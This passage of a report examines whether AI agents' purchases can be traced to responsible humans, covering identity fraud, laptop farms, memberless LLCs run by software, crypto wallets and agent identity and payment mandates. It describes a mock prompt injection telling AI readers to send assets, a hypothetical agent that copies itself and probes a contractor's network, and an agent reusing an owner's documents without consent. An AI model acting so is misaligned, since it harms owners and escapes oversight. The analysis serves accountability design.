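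About a third of the replies that asked for further documents did not specify that the documents had to identify the company's beneficial owner, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), a report by a network of investigative journalists. A representative's passport might have been enough. A bank that accepted it would have correctly confirmed a real person's identity without knowing who controlled the company.

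The bank experiment doesn't measure how often a forged or stolen identity gets through, because the companies existed and the emails gave truthful details about them. A bank's reply to a first email also didn't commit it to anything, and it might well have asked more questions before opening an account. The results are good evidence that many firms ask the wrong question or none, but much weaker evidence of how they would handle a convincing lie.

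### How common identity fraud is

The broadest official count comes from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects suspicious activity reports from banks and other financial firms. In *Identity-Related Suspicious Activity* (2024), FinCEN analysed the reports filed in 2021. About 1.6 million, or 42%, involved some abuse of identity, and they described $212 billion in suspicious activity. Impersonation, the most common form, accounted for more than two-thirds of these reports.

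The 42% is a share of reports of suspicious activity, so it doesn't mean that anything like 42% of accounts have the wrong name on them. A report records a bank's suspicion, which may be mistaken, and the dollar figure does not measure losses. The figures also leave out false identities that nobody suspected. FinCEN's numbers establish that banks meet the problem constantly, but we can't calculate from them how often identity checks fail.

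Figures for fraud in general include losses that don't involve identity theft. American Banker cites $12.5 billion in consumer losses reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for 2024, up 25% in a year, and more than $16.6 billion reported to the FBI. The largest category in the FTC's figures was investment scams, at $5.7 billion. Many scam victims approve the payment themselves, so the payer's name on the record is accurate. The FTC counts identity theft separately and received about 1.1 million reports of it in 2024, which include only cases that someone noticed.

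Synthetic identities are harder to count because there may be no victim to report the fraud, and a lender may write off the debt as an ordinary customer's failure to pay. In a 2019 paper, the Federal Reserve cited a consultancy's estimate that synthetic identity fraud cost American lenders $6 billion in 2016. That estimate is a poor guide to the present because it predates generative AI by several years.

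Officials have since warned that AI makes false documents easier to produce. In a November 2024 alert, FinCEN said financial firms had reported more suspected deepfakes (images, audio or video generated or altered by AI) since 2023. The schemes often involved fraudulent identity documents. In an April 2025 speech, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr urged banks to use AI themselves to detect deepfakes when they verify customers. The alert and the speech are reasons to think the older figures understate the problem, but neither gives the rate at which AI-made documents pass a bank's checks.

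### Christina Chapman's laptop farm

The closest human precedent for an agent that needs someone else's identity may be a remote worker who can't legally take the job. North Korea has sent thousands of computer specialists abroad, often to China or Russia, to earn money for the state by working online. Sanctions bar American companies from employing them, so to get an American salary, a worker needs an American's identity, an address where the employer can send a laptop, and a way to collect the pay.

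Christina Chapman, who lived in Litchfield Park, Arizona, supplied much of this for about three years. She helped workers verify stolen identities and received the laptops their employers sent, according to *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* (Gerut, 2025). She kept many of the laptops running in her house, which investigators call a laptop farm, so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. At one point she had so much work that she hired two assistants.

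The scheme brought in more than $17 million and involved 68 stolen identities, 309 American businesses and two international ones, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). The employers included a carmaker, an aerospace manufacturer and one of the five largest television networks. Chapman forged payroll cheques in the victims' names, received wages in her own accounts and sent the money abroad. She also shipped 49 laptops and other devices overseas, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. Attempts to get work at two US government agencies mostly failed.

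The employers' records named 68 people who had never worked for them. The employers reported the wages to the tax authorities in these people's names, which caused problems for some of them. Gerut describes false tax liabilities and one victim who could not get unemployment benefit because a worker was using the victim's Social Security number.

The official accounts of the case explain what connected Chapman to the scheme, but not what first led investigators to her. Federal agents searched her house in October 2023 and found more than 90 laptops, with notes recording the company and stolen identity each one belonged to. The workers' wages had passed through her bank accounts, and the laptops had gone to her address. When Chapman learned of the search, she deleted about ten Skype conversations with the workers.

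Chapman's laptop farm was also linked to the operation of Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold and rented out accounts in other people's names. He managed as many as 871 "proxy" identities, according to the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme aimed at denying revenue* (2024), and paid Americans to host laptops. The Justice Department later said that in autumn 2023 a customer unhappy with Didenko's laptop farm in Virginia told him to send a computer to Chapman's instead.

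Police arrested Chapman in May 2024, seven months after the search. She pleaded guilty in February 2025 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money. In July, Judge Randolph Moss sentenced her to 102 months in prison, six months less than prosecutors wanted. He also ordered her to forfeit $284,555.92 that was due to go to the North Koreans and to pay a further $176,850, her earnings from the scheme.

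Chapman told the FBI that she did not know North Korea was involved. Whether or not that was true, her arrest did not lead to the capture of the people she had worked for. The indictment charged three others as John Does, known only by aliases, and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information about them and a fourth conspirator.

Later cases are similar. A court sentenced Didenko to 60 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. In April 2026, two New Jersey men, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, received 108 and 92 months for a scheme that used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. Eight of the people charged with them were still at large, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker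 Scheme*.

The prosecutions had not ended the practice. In September 2026, federal agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*, also reported charges against two more Americans, whom prosecutors accuse of helping North Koreans earn over $3 million from about 70 companies. The raids and the charges both concerned stolen or bought identities.

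The workers in the Chapman case were people who could plan, improvise and recruit help, and they had a state behind them, so the case can't establish that an AI agent would succeed in the same way. But it does show that hundreds of employers, some of them very large, can keep paying the wrong person for years when the name on file belongs to a real person.

### Why one success may be enough

Someone applying under a false identity can fail many times and still get an account. At a conference that American Banker covered, Chris Ward, who runs enterprise payments at the bank Truist, described a similar imbalance in payments. He said the bank has to stop every fraudulent transaction, while the fraudsters "just have to get one through".

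The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. The numbers here are an illustration and don't describe any real bank. Suppose a check stops 95% of false applicants, so that each attempt has a 5% chance of passing. Suppose also that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. The chance that 45 attempts all fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself 45 times, which is about 10%. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

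1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90, or about 90%.

Fourteen attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of passing. If the check stopped 99% of false applicants, it would take 230 attempts to reach a 90% chance. A better check means the applicant needs more attempts, but it can't reduce the chance of passing to zero as long as the applicant can keep trying.

The same arithmetic applies to the company-formation experiment, where a customer who makes the average 11 approaches may still get no offer. If each approach independently had the first round's 8.7% chance of success, 11 approaches would give a 63% chance of an offer, and a customer would need 26 for a 90% chance.

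Real attempts are not independent, though. The same face, phone or address may appear in several applications, and banks compare applications and share some information about fraud. If a forged passport fails at one bank because of a visible flaw, it will probably fail at the next. In the extreme case, where all 45 attempts succeed or all fail, the chance of getting an account stays at 5% however many times the applicant tries.

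Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. Suppose nine invented people each apply to five banks, and all the banks consult the same database, so a person who fails at one fails at all five. The 45 applications then give only nine separate chances, and the probability that at least one person gets through is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%.

This kind of dependence also has a drawback for banks. An average of 2.25 applications out of 45 succeed in each version of the example, but if attempts succeed or fail together, the successes come in batches, so a single unnoticed weakness could let in every application that exploits it. Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the applicant, who may learn from a refusal or look for a less careful firm. The large gap between OECD and offshore firms in the Findley experiment suggests that the choice of firm matters a good deal.

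So the 90% figure is not a forecast. The safer conclusion is that a check's success rate per application, the figure a bank or its supplier would naturally quote, is not enough to estimate how likely a persistent applicant is to eventually get an account. That also depends on how many attempts the applicant can make. AI can make filling in the forms very cheap, but each new attempt may need a new identity.

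### What a false identity costs and leaves behind

Defenders of the view that purchases lead back to a responsible person reasonably reply that a false identity is rarely free, that using one creates records, and that someone often has to help. They argue that a stolen name therefore lengthens the trail from the purchase to the person in control but doesn't break it, and that each helper is another person the police can catch and question.

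The Chapman case supports much of this view. None of the 68 names would have led an investigator to the scheme's organisers, but the laptops had to go to a real house and the wages into real accounts, and Chapman's name was on both. An FBI official announcing her sentence said that even a government as sophisticated as North Korea's "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens". The police are also catching such helpers more often. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* says the two were the seventh and eighth American laptop hosts sentenced in five months.

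The cost is less of an obstacle than the reply implies. Chapman's fees came to about 1% of what the scheme brought in. In the Wang case, six American helpers received nearly $700,000, roughly 14% of the more than $5 million the scheme earned for North Korea. Even 14% is comparable to the commission an ordinary employment agency might charge. Longer prison sentences may raise the price, since a helper who expects nine years in prison should want more than 1%.

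Prosecutions are also a biased sample, because they include only helpers who left enough of a trail for investigators to follow. Gerut cites a UN estimate that North Korea earns up to $600 million a year from this kind of work. Chapman's scheme, one of the largest the Justice Department has charged, brought in about $17 million over roughly three years, or around 1% of the UN figure per year. That share isn't a detection rate, because the estimate is an upper figure and many other cases have reached court, but it does suggest that catching individual helpers leaves most of the business intact.

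The harder problem is that catching the helper may not lead to whoever is in control. Chapman went to prison while the John Does remained known only by aliases, and Zhang could not have identified the people behind the weapons even if she had wanted to. A helper who has dealt with an employer only online may not know whether the employer is a person in another country or an AI agent. The reply therefore works better when the aim is to find somebody to punish or to shut down a particular route than when it is to find out who made a purchase and stop them from making another.

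Chapman was useful to the scheme because employers post laptops to a physical address and pay wages into American accounts. The printer also needs a delivery address. An agent that used a stolen identity to buy computing time or software would need nothing delivered, so it would have one fewer reason to involve another person.

Helpers can also put forward a shell company instead of a false person. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang also created companies, with names such as Hopana Tech LLC and Independent Lab LLC, to make the workers look like the staff of legitimate American businesses. The companies had no employees or operations, but their financial accounts took in millions of dollars from the firms that had hired the workers.

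## The view that software can already own and pay through companies and wallets

The companies in the Wang case had human owners, who used them to hide other people. Some lawyers argue that a company can also operate without any human owning or controlling it. If so, an AI agent wouldn't need to borrow or steal a person's identity to buy a printer, because it could control a legal person of its own.

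This view challenges the first step of the argument that every purchase leads back to someone responsible. That step is that only legal persons can own money, hold accounts and make contracts. Few lawyers would dispute this as a statement of current law, but on this view a legal person could be a company with no human in charge. If an agent ran a company that had no owners and no human managers, the company would own the $400 printer and owe the price, and anyone who traced the purchase would get no further than the company.

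Software can hold and spend cryptocurrency without using a bank account, whether or not the law regards anyone as the owner.

### How a company could lose its last member

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that existing American law lets software run a company alone. His argument relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, which protects its owners, called members, from the company's debts. A contract called the operating agreement governs how the company makes decisions. Corporation statutes generally require human directors, but LLC statutes leave most management matters to the operating agreement.

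Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company will do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the computer that runs the software, and any rights in the software, to the company.
4. The founder leaves, so that the company has no members.

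The company still exists at this point, and its operating agreement still binds it to follow the software. If the software picks a printer, the company buys it. Legally, the software owns nothing, because the company owns the printer, the computer and even the rights in the software. Bayern argues that this hardly matters in practice, because nobody inside the company has the authority to overrule the software.

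Outsiders can still sue the company, regulators can restrict what it does, and the state can dissolve it. A court can rule against a defendant that fails to respond, so the software would need some way to hire a lawyer. Bayern suggests that the founder could put one on retainer before leaving. The software doesn't have to be sophisticated, and one of his examples is a simple program that brokers cloud storage.

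The first three steps draw little objection. The fourth is difficult because LLC statutes usually specify what happens when the last member leaves. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model for many states' statutes, the company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) discusses this limit and New York's 180-day limit.

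Bayern reads the 90 days as a default that the operating agreement can change. The uniform act lists the dissolution rules that an agreement cannot override, and this rule is not on the list. On that reading, a founder could presumably write 90 years instead of 90 days. Even if the company did dissolve, it would keep its legal existence while somebody wound up its affairs, which can take years. Bayern thinks software could do the winding up.

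### Scherer's reply

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about regulating AI, thinks the statutes do not permit this. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), he argued that a company without members is no longer an LLC, because New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons". The New York statute also refers to a manager as "him or her", which he took as a sign that legislators expected humans to have ultimate control. He also argued more broadly that a court would find the result absurd and refuse to allow it.

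Bayern answers the textual objections well. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same statute describes when a company with no members does not dissolve. Virginia lets an LLC begin without members and sets no default deadline for replacing the last member to leave. The uniform act's drafters deliberately allowed for "shelf" companies, which lawyers form in advance and keep until a client wants one. Companies have also managed other companies for decades, despite the phrase "him or her".

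But a shelf company is expected to gain a member later, whereas Bayern's founder leaves so that the company will never have another. A judge could accept the shelf company and reject Bayern's without holding that memberless companies are impossible. Bayern acknowledges this difference. His textual answers refute the claim that an LLC must have a member at every moment, but they are weaker evidence that it can permanently have none.

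Bayern is more persuasive about what would happen in court. A judge would probably hear of such a company only after it had been trading for some time. In his example, a robot's company buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company and sue. It is hard to say what a court should do. If it undid the sale, it would have to decide whether the previous owner could get the house back and keep the money. The neighbours would also have to explain what legal wrong they had suffered.

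Bayern also describes two methods that avoid the fourth step's main problem. In one, the founder forms two LLCs, makes each the sole member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company still has a member, so the rule about memberless companies doesn't apply. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, a UCLA law professor who is alarmed by the idea, thought Bayern's claim about memberless companies questionable but accepted that the pair would work.

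The other method keeps human members but makes them powerless. The founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. The founder then pays 20 of them to promise to always vote no. At most 980 members can then vote in favour, so no change can pass. In a post on Oxford University's law faculty blog, Bayern (2019) asked whether a company whose thousands of members can act only unanimously really differs from one with no members.

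A founder needs only one state to permit one of these arrangements, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs. The memberless version still rests on an interpretation of statutes, and Bayern himself expects some of the legal questions to be answered only after people have used such structures. The pair of companies looks considerably safer and also lets a founder leave software in charge.

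### LoPucki's algorithmic entities

LoPucki defines an "algorithmic entity" as a legal entity whose decisions an algorithm makes without human participation. A human may have written the algorithm but must no longer be able to modify it. LoPucki expected such entities to do best in crime, because they would be hard to catch and impossible to punish. A company would give the software an identity, so customers and suppliers could deal with it without knowing that no human was in control.

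LoPucki thought the software could hire people to open bank accounts, meet customers and appear in court. The bank would deal with a real employee with a real passport who, unlike a nominee owner, wouldn't have to lie about owning the company. An algorithmic entity would therefore need human staff, but it could replace them.

A company controlled by software would have more trouble if the bank asked who ultimately owned or controlled it. Under the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering rules, a beneficial owner is always a natural person. Bayern's two companies own each other, so the bank would find no human being however far it followed the chain of ownership. LoPucki concluded that such a company would have to either admit that an algorithm controlled it or falsely name someone. A bank that asked the question properly could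 refuse the account if the company admitted this, and would have a fraud to investigate if the company falsely named someone.

Government registries require less information. LoPucki complained in 2018 that American states sold companies without finding out who controlled them, and that a bill requiring disclosure had been stuck in Congress for nine years. Congress passed such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), who propose a kind of company that AIs would run and humans would own, note that LLC filings in Delaware and Wyoming don't have to name the owners either.

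The forecast about crime is more speculative, partly because few people would want to be the founder. A founder who stays on as the only member can normally rewrite the operating agreement and take the profits, but one who leaves gives up both. LoPucki suggested possible motives for leaving, including terrorism, enriching a chosen person or cause, and charity that follows a donor's wishes after death. Ordinary business owners have none of these motives, so most companies that AI agents run will probably have a human owner, at least on paper.

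Reyes (2021) describes how some states have tried to accommodate companies that run partly on code. Wyoming's 2021 law allows a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, to be an LLC if its founding documents identify it as one. A DAO's members coordinate through blockchain programs called smart contracts. The bill distinguished companies that members manage from "algorithmically managed" ones. *Wyoming's Legal DAO-saster*, in the newsletter metalex, objected that the bill never defined algorithmic management.

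Wyoming's original law let an algorithmically managed DAO form only if its smart contracts could be updated, which is nearly the opposite of Bayern's plan to leave nobody able to interfere. Students at a Brooklyn Law School clinic have still considered Wyoming's company law as a possible legal structure for an autonomous AI, according to the school's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025).

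### Manfred's company in Ohio

On 1 May 2026, ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company without direct instruction. It cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio as evidence, JBizNews reported. ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, said that to the company's knowledge no AI agent had previously started and completed the formation of its own corporation, according to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*.

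*Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by the blockchain firm BlockEden.xyz, reports that the agent applied online to the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, for an employer identification number (EIN) and received it in seconds. The agent also opened a bank account in the company's name and set up a wallet for more than 30 cryptocurrencies.

These achievements can sound greater than they are. The Ohio registration created the company, and the EIN only identifies a taxpayer, though Griffin (2026), in *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*, describes the EIN as a code that allows the agent to operate legally as a business. Several reports also stress that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures the bank account. This insurance protects the depositor if the bank fails, but it is not an endorsement of the depositor or of whoever gives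 the instructions.

The Ohio Revised Code (2021) defines an LLC's organizer as a "person executing the initial articles of organization". That person can be a human being or another company, but not software. Ohio also requires the company to appoint an agent in the state to receive legal papers.

The tax number is harder to get without a human. The IRS asks on its form for a "responsible party", the person who ultimately owns or controls the applicant. Unless the applicant is a government body, this must be an individual, and the IRS asks for that individual's own taxpayer number, which an AI agent doesn't have. If the application was truthful, the IRS has a human on file as the person in control of Aineko LLC.

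| Step | Whom the rules call for | What ClawBank's announcement and the coverage disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Registering the company | An organizer, who may be a company, and an agent in Ohio for legal papers | The company's name and state, but no organizer |
| Getting the tax number | A human responsible party with a taxpayer number | An online application, but no responsible party |
| Opening the bank account | The company, plus anyone the bank's own checks cover | That the bank received identifying details, but not whose |
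| Creating the crypto wallet | Nobody | The number of cryptocurrencies it can hold |

BlockEden.xyz says that no human signed anything, but also that the bank received the identifying information the law requires. Both statements could be true, because a person's details can appear on a form that the person never touched. Claw Times, a site covering AI agents, describes Conder as the founder of Fraction Software LLC in Kent, Ohio. Aineko LLC is also an Ohio company, so the simplest guess is that Conder or his firm supplied the names.

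According to JBizNews, a manifesto in Manfred's name mentioned a bank account before the Ohio company existed. A company can't hold an account before it exists, so that account must have belonged to another person or firm. It may have been a different account from the one BlockEden.xyz describes.

ClawBank had a reason to make the story sound dramatic, since the same announcement advertised that other agents could now use its tools to launch companies. Still, it is quite believable that an agent filled in the forms by itself, because they are online and most of the questions are simple. If ClawBank's account is right, the case is decent evidence that an agent can complete several official applications in a row, but poor evidence that the applications would have succeeded without a person's details. ClawBank's reported statements also don't say that every human member has left, which is the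 claim that matters most for Bayern's argument. Aineko LLC may be an ordinary small company that used an agent to do its paperwork.

### Accounts that an agent opens for its owner

Meow, a startup in San Francisco, sells a similar service. The Miami Herald reported that an AI agent can use it to form a company, obtain an EIN, open a business bank account, issue cards and send payments, all from one typed instruction. The company belongs to the user, so the bank account is not the agent's own. Meow's *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* addresses people who want a new company for each project and founders abroad who want one in the United States.

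The venture capital firm Archetype does not expect the Federal Reserve to recognise agents as financial actors any time soon, according to its page *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts*. With Meow, the agent completes the application and then runs the account within spending limits that the owner sets. In one of the page's examples, the user tells the agent to open an account "for my LLC". The LLC is the customer and owns the money, so the bank checks the identity of the company and its human representatives.

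An owner could ask for a virtual card with a $500 monthly limit, and the agent could buy the printer with it. The purchase would trace back to the owner's company, as it would with Dots or Muse, but a Meow user can also have an agent open new accounts. Archetype also lists uploading compliance documents among the agent's tasks. An agent that handles an owner's tax forms and identity details for one application could reuse them to open a second account in the owner's real name, without the owner's knowledge or consent.

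### Wallets and machine payments

Nobody has to approve a crypto wallet, so its holder doesn't have to answer a bank's questions. A wallet is essentially a private key, a long secret number that its holder uses to sign payments. A program can generate a key almost instantly, and the network accepts any payment with a valid signature, whether a person or a program produced it.

Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, contrasts public blockchains with regulated finance, where an agent cannot simply become a customer. On public blockchains, addresses controlled by software already deal directly with lending and trading programs. Gong therefore expects agents to experiment on blockchains first, but does not suggest that doing so is safer.

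In February 2026, the news site The Block reported that the crypto exchange Coinbase had released a tool to "give any agent a wallet". Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, is among the industry leaders who expect agents to far outnumber humans in online financial transactions, according to TodayOnChain's *AI agent forms its own company, gets ready to trade crypto*. The argument for crypto, which also serves the interests of people who run crypto exchanges, is that agents can't pass a bank's identity check but don't need to pass one to hold the key to a crypto wallet.

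Molly White, a critic of the industry, responded to the Coinbase news in *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material* with a mock instruction telling any AI reader that it would get the highest return by transferring all its assets to her. Agents can in fact mistake text on a web page for an instruction from their user, and if one sends cryptocurrency to a stranger, usually no bank can reverse the payment.

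Agents can already pay for digital services through x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase developed and named after 402, an old web error code that means "payment required". When an agent requests data, the seller's server replies with that code, a price and a payment address. The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar) and repeats the request with the payment attached. The server then releases the data, and neither side needs to learn the other's name.

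Someone still has to put the first money in the wallet unless the agent earns it. If that person bought the coins on a regulated exchange, the exchange has probably checked their identity. Payments on a public blockchain are visible, so an investigator may be able to trace later ones back to that purchase. This would identify the person who funded the wallet, who may not be the one using it now.

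An agent can also hold a key without owning the money. Gong treats the legal principal as a human being or an institution, with the agent acting under delegated authority. If a person gave an agent the only copy of a key and then died, the coins would presumably belong to the person's estate, but only the agent could spend them. Fagan points out that property law can reassign abandoned property when nobody can trace the original owner. A court could use those rules to decide who should have the coins, but it couldn't directly move them without the key.

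An agent with a wallet comes closest to managing without anyone's identity when it buys computing time or data. The wallet is much less useful for buying a printer, because the shop would have to accept cryptocurrency or the agent would need a service that converts it, and the carrier would still need an address.

### Laws that refuse AI legal personhood

Several American states have ruled out treating AI itself as a legal person. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, criticises the Idaho and Utah laws and the idea that personhood depends on human genetics.

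These laws hardly affect Bayern's argument. He asks a state to recognise an LLC, which every state already does, and to enforce the LLC's operating agreement, without recognising software as a person. The same goes for Aineko LLC and the companies that Meow's customers form.

House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, is better targeted than a bill that only denies AI legal personhood. It would also bar AI systems from owning property, including financial accounts, and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. That could reach an Ohio company whose operating agreement gives software every decision. It would be less effective against a company formed in another state, because that state's law would govern the company's internal management, or against an owner who signs whatever the software recommends.

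Official bodies have occasionally considered giving AI systems legal personality of their own. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause, but by 2020 it opposed the idea. In a 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, raised legal personality for some AI systems as a radical option and suggested that current systems might not be advanced enough to justify it.

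The main objection is still that people would use such entities to avoid liability, an objection Bryson, Diamantis and Grant raised in 2017. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* makes the same point about AI companies, and *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) adds that AI can take part in commerce without any new kind of legal person. Companies already provide most of what an agent would need. They can also protect the people behind them from liability, although courts sometimes hold owners who use a company for fraud personally liable.

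That exception is of little use against Bayern's pair of companies, which have no human owner. The premise that only legal persons can own money and make contracts still holds, since the printer shop would have a company to sue. But the premise doesn't guarantee that the company has a human being behind it or any money. This would matter little to a shop that takes payment before it ships the printer, but a good deal to a supplier that gave the company credit, or to anyone trying to stop it from buying something dangerous. A state could dissolve both companies, but that wouldn't switch off the software, which might still have a copy of its wallet key on another computer.

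## The view that the link between agent and person has to be built

Bank accounts, company registers and card payments existed long before AI agents, and nobody designed them to show which person an agent is acting for. When an honest owner lets an agent use the company card, the records happen to lead to the right person, but they may not if the name on the account is stolen or the company has no human owner. Some lawyers, economists and computer scientists therefore want to use law and technology to create a deliberate link between agent and person, which anyone dealing with the agent could check.

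Like Balkin, most of them want humans to answer for what agents do. They disagree with the four-step argument over whether existing records are good enough to make that happen. A court can't apply the attribution rules until somebody establishes whose agent it was.

### Thin identification

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call the task of tying each AI action to some human principal "thin identification". They think human liability won't be enough, so they also want "thick identification", which means telling AI agents apart so that the law can act on the agent itself.

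In their example, a person lets an AI agent speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist. An agent that identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the route, but nobody admits to running it. A court can't consider whether the person behind that agent was careless until it knows whose agent it was.

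Sometimes the information linking an agent to a person is missing, and some people will also hide it. Arbel and colleagues point out that it is "millions of times easier" to start a new copy of an AI model than to steal a human identity or manufacture a corporate one. Even users who mean no harm have a reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace, since any agent they use could make them liable.

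"Millions of times" is a figure of speech, and a new instance still can't buy a printer by itself because it has no bank account. But the comparison shows why a label on an instance is of little use on its own. If a shop bans instance 48,211 for fraud, the same user can return a second later with instance 48,212. A label becomes useful only when it leads to something hard to replace, such as a person whose identity a bank has checked.

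### Agent identifiers and delegated authority

Several technical designs try to supply that connection, and they establish different things.

| Design | Record | Who checks it | What a valid record establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A number for one instance of an AI system | Anyone who deals with that instance | Which system it is and who runs it |
| Authenticated delegation | Linked credentials for a user, an agent and a permission | The website or bank the agent signs in to | That this user gave this agent this permission |
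| Payment mandate | A signed description of a purchase, or of limits on purchases | The shop and the payment firms | That the holder of the user's key approved it |
| Know Your Agent | An entry showing that a payment firm or platform has vetted the agent | Card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces | That the agent passed that firm's checks |

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed the identifiers in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They compared them to aircraft identifiers, which pick out one particular Boeing 747 and can also lead to information about other aircraft of the same type. An AI identifier would pick out an instance, such as a single chat session, and lead to facts about the system, such as its safety certificates. Investigators would know whom to investigate after an incident, and anyone facing a malfunctioning system would know whom to contact to shut it down.

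Such an identifier on the order would let the printer shop find the company that runs the agent. That company would normally know which customer gave the instruction, but the shop would have to ask. The identifier also wouldn't show whether the customer had agreed to spend $400.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes a way for users to give agents limited permission to act for them. It builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. An identity provider vouches for the user with a token, a signed digital record, and a separate token describes the agent. The user then issues a delegation token that refers to both and states what the agent may do. A website can verify the signatures and refuse any request outside those limits.

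This would help the banks that couldn't tell in autumn 2026 whether customers had directed the agents in their accounts. With a delegation token, the bank would see a delegate instead of the owner, as it does when a bookkeeper has a separate login. The owner could cancel the agent's access without changing the password. A thief who stole the token from the agent developer's servers could do only what the token allowed, whereas a stolen password might give access to the whole account.

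Owners will usually describe what they want in ordinary language, though, and somebody has to turn that into rules a computer can enforce. A limit of $500 is easy to enforce, but "a printer that suits a small office" isn't.

### A mandate for the printer

A mandate is a signed record of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or pay. Mandates are the basis of the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, which Google published in September 2025 with support from more than 60 companies.

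Suppose the owner of the printer company will be in meetings all day and wants the agent to buy without asking again. In AP2's original design, the purchase would go roughly as follows:

1. The agent turns the owner's request into an intent mandate for one office printer, at no more than $450, before Friday.
2. The owner reads the mandate and signs it with a key stored on their phone.
3. The agent finds a printer for $400, and the shop signs a description of the cart, which fixes the model and the price.
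4. Software compares the cart with the intent mandate and finds that it falls within the limits.
5. A payment mandate goes to the card network and the bank that issued the card, so that both can see that an agent was involved and that the owner wasn't present.

If the owner had been available, they would have signed the cart itself. That is better evidence, because it names the exact printer.

If the agent instead fills the cart with forty printers for $16,000, the comparison fails and the order should stop. If the shop shipped them anyway, the owner would probably have to pay without a mandate. But a shop that has received a mandate for one printer should know that the owner doesn't expect forty, so the order would fall within the UNCITRAL model law's exception, which could protect the owner.

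A vague mandate gives much less protection. If the owner signs for "office equipment, up to $500 a month", the mandate also covers a $400 shredder or the wrong printer, even if the agent chose that printer because a seller's web page contained misleading instructions.

Visa and Mastercard announced their own schemes in 2025. In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs its requests to a shop so that the shop can distinguish it from an unknown bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them payment tokens in place of the customer's card number. By December 2026, ChatGPT Wallet gave consumers something close to the version of AP2 in which the owner is present. Signed limits for purchases that nobody reviews would be more useful for autonomous agents, but OpenAI still described such delegation as a plan.

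### Know Your Agent

The payments industry uses "Know Your Agent", a phrase adapted from Know Your Customer, as a broad name for checks on which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. In *'Know your agent'*, Gordon (2026) quotes Zhuoqun Bian, president of the Chinese company Ant Digital Technologies, who reduced the checks to three questions: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?"

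Gong gives a longer list. Once an agent can start a payment, a market needs to establish five things:

1. who authorised the action
2. what mandate constrained it
3. which counterparty the agent chose
4. whether the seller delivered
5. how anyone could reconstruct the action afterwards.

The mandate for the printer and the shop's signature on the cart together cover the first three. For delivery, the owner still depends on the carrier's photograph of a box. Reconstruction requires somebody to keep all these records together, but the agent's provider, the shop, the bank and the carrier may each hold only some of them.

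A bank mostly checks a customer once, but an agent can change with each software update and can pass work to others. Gong describes an agent that relies on a model, a data provider and a wallet operator, each of which relies on other companies' software. Checking only the agent at the start of that chain isn't enough, because any later step that affects the money could exceed what the principal authorised.

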